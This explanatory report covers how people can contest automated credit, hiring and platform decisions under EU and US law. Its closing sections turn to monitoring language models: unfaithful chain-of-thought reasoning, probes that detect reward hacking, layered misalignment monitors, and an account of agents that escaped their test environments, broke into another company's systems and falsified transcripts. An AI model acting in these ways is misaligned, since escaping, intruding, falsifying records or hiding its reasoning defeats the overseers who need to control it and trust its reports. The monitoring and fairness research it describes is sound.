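Whichever decision is correct, the models that make the other one are wrong, so the estimated probability of an error is at least 35%. This figure applies to the process that produces the models, and does not mean that her refusal has a 35% chance of being wrong. If refusal is correct, the lender's model got her case right and the 35 that approve her got it wrong. The disagreement shows that her result partly depended on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for a person to review it but does not prove that she should have the loan.

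She might also offer facts that the model never used, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts "overruling evidence" if they would change the correct decision. They argue that decision-makers should consider all available evidence, and support this with a theorem that basing ideal predictions on more facts does not increase the number of mistaken decisions on average.

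That result is guaranteed only for a threshold of 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% chance of repayment and has a group of applicants who each appear to have an 85% chance. It approves them all, and 15% default. New evidence shows that half of them have a 95% chance and the other half 75%, so the lender approves only the safer half. Defaults fall to 2.5% of the group, but the rejected applicants who would have repaid make up 37.5% of the group, so the lender's mistakes rise from 15% to 40%.

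More evidence still benefits the lender, because an 80% threshold implies that a default costs it four times as much as losing a good customer. But more evidence does not necessarily reduce the number of people the lender wrongly refuses.

In practice, the applicant would have to persuade a person, because the lender has no model ready for whatever evidence she brings. In *A cold, technical decision-maker*, Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues (2020) use "negotiability" to mean the ability to go beyond formal criteria and work flexibly around a system. They held workshops with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants thought AI was good at mechanical tasks but largely incapable of subjective or morally complex judgements.

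### When a counterfactual is enough

Huang and Grote set a lower bar than Freiesleben and colleagues. They define contestability as giving someone information she can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and a demand for a review also counts. The information must show a serious possibility of error but need not prove that an error occurred. By this standard, the applicant whom the model would have approved for a slightly larger loan could plausibly demand a review, although the same evidence would not justify overturning the refusal.

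They also consider discrimination. If an applicant learns that she would have been offered an interview had she been white, that may be enough to contest the decision. The Finnish tribunal relied on similar comparisons with a woman and a Swedish speaker. It would not have been enough for Behm to learn that a better test result would have got him a job. He would also have had to show that his illness lowered his score and was not relevant to his work.

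In a medical example, a model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue. It would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, which tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual reason for the prediction does not apply to him. The counterfactual about meat helps him see which missing fact to raise, but only because he knows enough about nutrition and his illness.

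Getting the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a non-white woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would not have changed the result. Checking each feature separately would miss this. With three yes-or-no features there are 7 combinations of changes to check, and with ten there are 1,023. An organisation that wants to avoid a challenge can also choose a counterfactual that is true but harmless to it, such as that the candidate would have succeeded with a degree.

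Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model several times, with help from a caseworker who knows the model and similar cases. The number of questions has to be limited, because enough answers could reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend limited access to what-if questions, but they want people to see their own data, learn how much the predictions of equally good models differ in their case, and submit further evidence. Neither paper tests whether people with this kind of access win more appeals.

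### Blaming the applicant

Explanations can also affect whom people hold responsible. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* that post-hoc explanations can draw attention away from a system's developers. People may blame an algorithm that gives reasons because it seems like an agent that acts on them. They may instead blame a person who was told how to get a better result, because she seems to control that result. If a lender tells an applicant that $5,000 more income would have been enough, she appears to have had a choice, even if she could not find better-paid work.

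Developers can encourage this impression because they decide which explanations people receive. Lima and colleagues cite research in which people blamed AI systems that made bail decisions about as much as human judges. This is evidence that people blame algorithms, but not specifically that explanations shift blame onto applicants. The latter claim rests mainly on reasoning about perceived control. Lima and colleagues still support giving explanations, but recommend testing them with the people who will receive them. They also recommend preferring interpretable models and keeping records from the initial decision to commission a system onward.

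Tools for contesting decisions can create a similar burden. Huang and Grote point out that developers and organisations have to show that a model is reliable in general, but a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself. A lender could do much of this work for her. It could show all applicants their records before deciding, which would expose mistakes like the one in Aisha's file. It could also train 100 equally good models, see which applicants got different results from different models, and have a person review those applications before refusing anyone.

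## What the law requires: explanation, human review or monitoring

Showing applicants their records and rechecking doubtful refusals both cost money, so a lender may do neither unless the law compels it. Legal duties on automated decisions fall into three kinds:

| Duty | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the decision | A wrong fact in one file, an unlawful criterion | Patterns across many files |
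| Have a person review it | A relevant circumstance missing from the file | Mistakes that look plausible |
| Measure the results | Gaps between groups, drift | The grounds for one refusal, harm to groups that nobody counts |

European data protection law relies mainly on explanation and review, while banking supervision and a New York City law on hiring software rely on measurement.

### Explaining the decision

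An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit rating company, had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy. She sought an explanation, and the case reached the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU). The court's judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is now the main authority on what an explanation of an automated decision must contain.

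She relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had broken the law, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the company had already told her enough.

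A second court asked an expert what information the woman would need. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received on each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The company would also have to give her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A company cannot meet this duty by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, nor can it refuse to explain because its system is complex. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which states how far different data would have changed the result. If the real assessment differed from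 the one she received, the company must explain the difference.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, since a plausible account of some other calculation would not satisfy it. But an applicant without the formula cannot easily tell whether an account is faithful. The court's ruling on trade secrets partly helps with this problem. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges held that EU law does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. National courts still decide the individual disputes, as the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) points out. According to Rijo's *Explaining automated decision-making* (2026), an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave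 a credit agency four weeks to provide proper information.

#### Credit and the AI Act

The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, covers more cases. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision, the lender must explain the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision, and the borrower can ask for a review (Górski, 2026, *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*). The directive also requires lenders to base the assessment on relevant information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The Finnish credit score, with its points for mother tongue, would be hard to defend under that rule.

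Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends a right to explanation beyond credit. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes systems for hiring and for access to public benefits. A person has this right if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

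This right also covers decisions that a person makes with a model's help, but it applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. According to a commentary published by AlgoSoc, a research programme, it is therefore likely to remain secondary to the GDPR. BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

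#### Do technical explanations meet these duties?

Górski argues that SHAP values, LIME weights and similar outputs do not by themselves meet the duty in consumer credit, because how someone reached a decision is different from what justifies it. People expect a judge to connect the facts to the law, not to describe which neurons fired. A lender should likewise set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that links them.

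If a lender tells an applicant that debt added 30 points to her risk score, she can do little with that information. If it tells her that she repays €900 a month out of an income of €2,000, and that its limit is 40% of income, she can check both figures and dispute the limit. But the lender could write this justification afterwards even if the model had refused her for another reason, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not permit explaining a decision by a rule that was not applied. A lender therefore needs a justification the applicant can use and evidence that it matches the model.

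Górski's evidence on how people read technical explanations comes largely from lawyers, who were unsure how to interpret passages highlighted by LIME and SHAP. It is weaker evidence against giving loan applicants counterfactual explanations, which the EU's judges thought could be enough.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) instead proposes fixing technical explanations by adding a plain-language card. Small changes in a case can produce a different counterfactual, so a loan applicant may read too much into the one she receives. The card would state which conclusions she can and cannot draw, based on mathematical guarantees about that explanation. For instance, it might state that a higher income would reverse the refusal only if everything else in her file stayed the same. The paper develops cards for loan counterfactuals and for SHAP in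 medical diagnosis, and argues that they could help organisations meet the AI Act's transparency duties.

#### Principal reasons in American credit law

American law requires less than an explanation of the system's logic. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must generally notify a refused applicant within 30 days and either give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. The lender cannot say only that she failed to reach the required score.

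The official commentary on Regulation B accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender may compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. In an invented example with a pass mark of 80, the choice changes the answer:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants |
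|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Payment history | 35 | 40 | 47 |
| Time in job | 15 | 12 | 17 |

She loses the most points on income (10) when compared with people who only just passed, but on payment history (12) when compared with all applicants. Both reasons come from the real scorecard, and either could help her find a wrong entry in her file. But a lender that gave only the main reason would direct her to her income or her payment history depending on which comparison it used.

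### Having a person review the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person get human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. European regulators hold that a token review does not count, so a decision is still solely automated if an employee approves every score.

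The SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 closed a gap in this rule by treating a credit score as an automated decision in itself when the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the refusal had counted as the decision, the lender would have had to explain a method it did not know, while SCHUFA, the credit agency that knew the method, would have had no duty to explain it. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

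#### The Uber fine

The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns work rather than credit. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes how Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it flagged suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low. If ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. Blocked drivers lost their income from Uber. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

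The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about them. It made the first finding because no human had intervened in the decisions at all, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August 2026, and the authority published it four days later. The EDPB dates the conduct to between 2018 and 2022, while Gore-Langton's *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) gives 2020 to 2022.

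Uber has appealed the fine, which it calls disproportionate, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Gore-Langton reports that Uber says its current policies include human review, that drivers can contest suspensions, and that software alone no longer deactivates anyone permanently. The EDPB reports that the violations have stopped. The appeal matters because, according to PPC Land, courts have annulled or are still reviewing nearly 40% of announced GDPR fines by value.

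Some of the French drivers were suspected of taking needless detours to raise their fares. A reviewer who asked a driver about a detour might have learned that a road was closed, which the route data might not show. Human review is good at finding such facts, but it is less reliable when the reviewer has only the same data as the software, since people in experiments often accept plausible mistakes. Draft guidance from the Dutch authority therefore requires reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. Review on request also depends on people knowing about it, and nearly two in five Dutch residents in the authority's survey did not know they had this right.

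#### Looser rules in Britain, new ones in California

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026. As Rijo explains, organisations there may now make significant decisions automatically if they provide safeguards, except where the decision involves sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The safeguards include telling people about the decision and letting them contest it and obtain human intervention. A British platform could let software block a driver and involve a person only after the driver objects, so the driver would lose income in the meantime even if the objection succeeded.

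In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar shift for the GDPR. The proposal would turn Article 22 into a list of conditions for automated decisions and make clear that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it.

From 1 January 2027, California's rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in significant decisions, such as those on loans, housing and jobs. Businesses must tell people before using the technology, explain its logic on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out. These duties do not apply if a person with authority to change the decision understands and analyses the technology's output.

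### Measuring the results

#### The AI Act's logs and incident reports

For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires explanation, human review and monitoring, and its rules on monitoring are the most detailed. Providers, the companies that develop or sell a system, must build it to record events automatically. Deployers, the organisations that use it, must monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. Providers must also run a post-market monitoring system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines this monitoring as collecting and reviewing experience from the system's use to find any need for corrective action.

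Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning of them. The definition covers deaths, serious damage to health and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could count, but it will be reported only if someone notices it. The Act does not specify which fairness measure to monitor or how large a gap is acceptable. A six-month log is also too short for a lender that learns two years later who defaulted.

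Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but technical standards were late, and the EU postponed the duties a few days before that date. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the main requirements start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields and on 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education and essential services among the fields with the 2027 date. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

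The start date of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026, and the amendment does not expressly change it. But the amendment postpones the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

A system already in use when the main requirements start must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, although public authorities must make their systems comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also lets providers and deployers, in exceptional cases and where strictly necessary, process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias.

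#### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires one specific measurement. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

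For tools that produce scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The city's rules require ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. An invented example shows why the combinations matter:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40 of 100 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0.50 |
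| Black men | 20 of 100 | 20% | 0.50 |
| Black women | 40 of 100 | 40% | 1.00 |

An auditor who compared only men with women, or only Black candidates with white candidates, would find a selection rate of 30% for every group and a ratio of 1.00.

The impact ratio measures how close groups' selection rates are to equal, and the law sets no minimum for it. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.50 has complied with the city's audit requirement, though rejected candidates may be able to use the ratio as evidence in a discrimination claim.

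The enforcement record is weak. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for enforcement had received two complaints in two years. Candidates can hardly complain about a missing audit if they do not know that a tool screened them. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

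#### American rules on discriminatory effects

Publishing a bad ratio has consequences only if another law makes the gap unlawful. In the United States, that law is the doctrine of disparate impact. Under it, a practice that disproportionately harms a protected group can be illegal even if the organisation did not intend to discriminate, unless it can justify the practice.

The federal government has largely stopped using the disparate impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then told staff to close complaints based only on the doctrine. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove it from its credit rules.

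In employment, however, Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and a presidential order cannot repeal it, so workers can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide collective action to proceed on the claim that Workday's software disadvantaged applicants over 40. Measurements therefore remain useful as evidence, but individuals now have to bring more of the cases themselves.

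#### How banks check their models

Banks had duties of this kind long before the AI Act. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC, another American bank regulator, issued guidance on model risk that became an industry standard. The regulators asked banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and have staff independent of the developers challenge the results. British supervisors have applied similar principles to large banks since 2024.

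Suppose a model predicts that 4% of a bank's 1,000 borrowers, or 40 people, will default. If the model is right, chance would rarely produce more than about 52 defaults, so the bank should investigate the model if 62 borrowers default. This check is effective because the bank loses money when the model underestimates defaults. It does not identify rejected applicants who would have repaid, or show whether the model uses an unlawful criterion.

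### One hiring tool under all three duties

Suppose a company uses the same tool to screen applicants in New York and Vienna. In each city, the tool advances 400 of 1,000 men and 330 of 1,000 women. Recruiters read only the applications it advances.

In New York, the impact ratio for women is 33 / 40, or 0.825. The company publishes the ratio and keeps using the tool. The ratio is above the four-fifths threshold used as a rule of thumb in American employment law, although a gap of seven percentage points between groups of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The company tells candidates which qualities the tool assesses, but the city's law does not entitle them to reasons for a rejection.

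A rejected applicant in Vienna can probably demand an explanation under the GDPR, because no person looked at her application. The company tells her she would have advanced without a 14-month gap in her employment. She knows the gap was parental leave, which gives her a strong ground for a complaint. She cannot tell from her own case how many others the tool has rejected for the same reason.

Human review could correct her result, because a recruiter who reads her application and hears about the leave may well advance her. The recruiters' current work does not count as review of the rejections, because they never open those files. The company therefore needs a legal basis for automating the rejections and may have to offer a review to anyone who asks. Even then, the tool will keep penalising applicants who do not ask for one.

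Her complaint gives the company a reason to sort its records by leave gap, which the New York audit did not require. The company finds that the tool advanced 320 of the 800 women without a gap, or 40%, the same rate as for men. It advanced only 10 of the 200 women with a gap, or 5%. The ratio of 0.825 had combined these two groups. If 15 of the 190 rejected women with a gap had asked for a review and all had succeeded, the other 175 would still have been rejected.

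The company can produce this count only if it kept the records. The AI Act will require logs from December 2027, but not for this tool if the company already uses it by then and its design does not change significantly. The company may also want to defend the penalty by showing that people with such gaps do worse in the job. It has almost no evidence either way, because it has considered only ten such people. To find out, it would have to interview and hire some of the others, which none of these laws requires.

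## Explaining and monitoring language models that make decisions

The hiring tool in New York and Vienna could have been a simple scorecard, but recruitment platforms increasingly use large language models. These neural networks, trained on vast amounts of text, process a whole application and generate a written answer.

With a scorecard, someone has to work out the reasons for a rejection from the points. A language model can write its own reasons, either in its answer or in a chain of thought, the working it writes out before answering. Anyone can read this text, but it is itself an output of the model and makes the model interpretable only if it is faithful. Its faithfulness needs testing, just as it does for a list of SHAP values.

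Many language models also work as agents, carrying out a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or an email account. A recruiting agent might open 500 applications, look candidates up online, rank them and send invitations. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of being right, all 20 will be right only 82% of the time. An agent can also rule candidates out without appearing to make a decision, for example by never opening the last 100 applications.

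A language model also has no fixed list of inputs. A résumé can reveal a candidate's sex through a name, a sports club or a turn of phrase. No test covers every combination of résumé, job and employer's instructions.

People who oversee such a system can watch its stated reasoning, its internal computation or its actions:

| | What it consists of | Example in hiring | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
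| Stated reasoning | The text in which the model gives its reasons | "Lacks management experience" | Influences that the text leaves out |
| Internal computation | Activations, the numbers the network calculates as it reads and writes | A pattern that differs between men's and women's names | Patterns that nobody has learned to recognise |
| Actions | Answers, messages and uses of tools | Opening 400 of 500 files and inviting 30 people | The grounds for each choice |

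### One résumé under different names

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) compared all three in hiring. They took 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changed the names to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate, and asked language models whether to interview each one. Since the rest of the résumé stayed the same, a systematic gap in interview rates had to come from the name. The test is narrower than counterfactual fairness, because it ignores any effect race may already have had on a candidate's schooling or career.

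Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to remove such gaps. Karvonen and Marks confirmed this for short, simple prompts, averaging the results across four anti-bias instructions. They then kept the instructions and added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In Mistral Small 24B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 percentage points to 11. OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when the details came from Meta's careers page.

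The effects of small changes to the prompt were hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity in Meta's description caused the bias, but deleting that language left the bias about as large, so the cause is unknown.

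Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no justification that mentioned race or gender. They also looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the name, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. None of the reasoning for these mentioned either attribute, though with only 63 cases the true rate of such mentions could still be as high as about 5%. Some of the 63 may have been borderline cases where any change of wording would have changed the decision, but such decisions should change in both directions about equally often, so they cannot account for a gap of 10 points.

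A recruiter who checked the rejections by reading the reasons would therefore have missed the bias. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU's Court of Justice required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied". An EU employer that sent the same reasons to a rejected candidate could not assume that they described that procedure.

### Removing race and gender from the computation

Karvonen and Marks next tried to correct the models from inside. At each layer, a network represents what it is reading as a long list of numbers, or vector. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a direction in the space of these vectors, so that moving along the direction makes the concept more or less present. The method works as follows:

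1. Run the model on artificial examples that differ in race, and average the vectors for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other and scale each number by how much it normally varies. The result, adjusted to length 1, is the direction u.
3. Measure how far each group's average lies along u, and take the midpoint, b.
4. While the model reads a real résumé, replace every vector v with

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

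Here v · u is the position of v along the direction u. Suppose the averages for the two groups lie at 3 and −1, so b is 1. Vectors at 2.5 and −0.4 would both move to 1. Afterwards every résumé has the same position along u, while the rest of each vector is unchanged. The researchers did the same for gender, in every layer and for every word.

The correction requires access to a model's activations, so it could be applied only to the four downloadable models. It reduced the gaps to under 1 percentage point in most settings and under 2.5 in all of them. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 and 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 in the other two. Even when the résumés had no names but listed membership of a college alumni network, the models favoured graduates of historically Black colleges such as Howard over graduates of Georgetown or Emory. The correction reduced this bias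 too. A college signals more than race, but the correction used directions found from examples that had nothing to do with colleges, which suggests that race was at least part of the reason for the bias.

Outcome testing was the most useful method in this study. Swapping the names revealed the bias, measured it and showed that the correction had reduced it. The models' stated reasons, the only explanations in the ordinary sense, did not help. The correction came from the internal method, which changed the models' representation of race. Because this changed their decisions, it is also evidence that the representation influenced them. But the internal method does not explain why the models favoured one group, and it would not give a rejected candidate any reasons.

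The researchers also had to decide in advance which biases to look for. They tested two racial groups and two genders, without detailed job descriptions, and did not cover age, disability or pregnancy. Swapping names would not have revealed the penalty for parental leave in the Vienna example. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the gaps may be a different size in current ones. But an employer can cheaply repeat the test on whatever model and prompt it uses, whereas a human recruiter asked to judge the same résumé twice would remember it.

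*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) extends this approach to many candidate attributes, with tests on hiring, loans and university admissions. For each attribute, the method compares the model's decisions on pairs of inputs that differ in it, and keeps those that make a statistically significant difference. It then drops attributes that the model mentions in its reasoning, which leaves the unstated biases. The comparison uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decision changed:

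(n₁ − n₂)² / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose that changing an attribute turns 60 loan refusals into approvals and 30 approvals into refusals. The statistic is 30² / 90, or 10, and a value at least this large would arise by chance about 0.16% of the time. That would be convincing if the researchers tested only one attribute. But if they test 50, they have to divide the usual 5% limit by 50, and this result is slightly above the new limit of 0.1%. Testing more attributes makes it more likely that the right one is included, but more data is needed to confirm it.

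### How often written reasoning leaves out the cause

Researchers often measure omissions more generally by putting a misleading hint, such as a suggested answer, in a question. If the model switches to that answer, the hint influenced it, and the researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) applies such a test to downloadable reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before a separate answer. It sorts 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced the model:

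| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain of thought omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The hint was missing from the chain of thought in about 12% of cases and from the final answer in about 67%. So in more than half of all cases, someone could have seen the hint's influence only by reading the full text. A job applicant will usually see only the answer, and an employer can read the chain of thought only if the developer makes it available.

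The 12% probably understates unfaithful reasoning, because the study looked for keywords. A chain of thought that mentions a suggested answer and then dismisses it would count as acknowledging the hint, even if the hint determined the final answer.

Earlier figures were worse. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned such hints in its reasoning in 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. These rates are not directly comparable with the newer ones because the hints, models and scoring differed. *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the problem back to still earlier work on how biased prompts distort models' answers without the models acknowledging it. It also finds that the rate varies widely between model families, and that in every family the reasoning mentions hints involving social pressure less often than hints involving breaking a rule.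 An employer therefore cannot apply a rate measured on one model, or for one kind of influence, to another.

Karvonen and Marks suggest that written reasoning may be more faithful on hard problems, where the model needs to write out steps to reach an answer. A model can screen a résumé without writing out any steps, so the reasoning it gives can justify a choice that did not depend on that reasoning. If they are right, written reasoning will become less informative as models manage harder tasks without it.

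OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the chain of thought of Astra, a model released in September, was less likely to contain incriminating information than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Britain's AI Security Institute measured the length of mathematics problem that each model could solve half the time without writing any reasoning. This rose from 3.6 minutes for Sol to 30.9 for Astra, though the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. The institute could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but found it more compressed, with more unclear phrases.

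### The dispute over reading a model's internals

If a model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide, one response is to examine its computation directly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prominent case for this in an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI and hoped that by 2027 interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model. He noted that opacity can keep models out of uses such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations. He also described an exercise in which one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the tools were necessary.

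The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, took a more modest view, arguing that these methods are unlikely to detect deception reliably and should form one imperfect layer of defence among several. They capture only part of what a network computes, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that nothing is there. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post that argues for reading models' internals, quotes Nanda's team as writing in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models acting over many steps.

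Layers of monitoring add more protection when they miss different problems. If monitors of reasoning, actions and activations each miss 20% of problems, 0.8% of problems escape all three when the misses are independent, and 20% do when all three miss the same problems. Henry gives a reason to hope for some independence. A model can defeat a behavioural test by behaving differently when watched, but this does not obviously defeat a method that reads what the model computes.

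Recent results support using a model's internals to detect faults that people can already name. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, built probes to detect it in real time. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, like a credit scorecard. Training a probe usually requires labelled examples of the behaviour, just as Karvonen and Marks needed examples labelled by race. These results therefore do not establish that a scan could reveal problems nobody had thought to look for, which is Amodei's larger hope.

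### What OpenAI monitors

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry recounts that OpenAI later said its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. This supports monitoring models' stated reasoning, even though that reasoning leaves things out.

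The investigation afterwards was also limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Redwood Research worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found small falsifications by the agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out others. It had no access to the main model involved. Henry points out that, as far as the published reports indicate, nobody ever examined that model's internals.

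OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system for detecting misalignment, which means that a model pursues something its developers or users did not intend. The system starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews behaviour, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and finally a response by people. OpenAI monitors everything Astra does as an agent, including its written reasoning. It also monitors outside customers' use of Astra whenever the model operates tools.

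Layered monitoring is useful partly because serious problems are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million actions are harmful, and that a probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 90 harmful actions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is under 1%. If a second layer with the same error rates reviews only the flagged actions, it flags 81 harmful and about 100 harmless ones. People can investigate 181 cases, but the system now misses 19 harmful actions instead of 10.

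The number of flags a model receives depends on how often it misbehaves and how often the monitor detects it. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI presents this as an improvement in alignment, and it may be one. But Astra's reasoning reveals less than Sol's, so some of the decline could come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour, although monitors that also see actions should limit this effect.

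A monitor must also cover the right activity. In a three-week test of OpenAI's system, METR and Redwood researchers found that it did not initially cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run for models at least as capable as Astra. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) adds fixed tests and adversarial audits to this monitoring and describes the limits of each.

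These checks might still miss a biased hiring decision. In Karvonen and Marks's study, GPT-4o reviewed the reasoning, much as a reviewing model does in a layered system, and found no bias because each rejection looked reasonable by itself. The bias was visible only when many decisions were compared.

### A risk claim that depends on limited abilities

Developers cite such evidence to argue that their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is structured much like an assurance case. It divides the argument about misalignment into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to undermine oversight unnoticed. Others are that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

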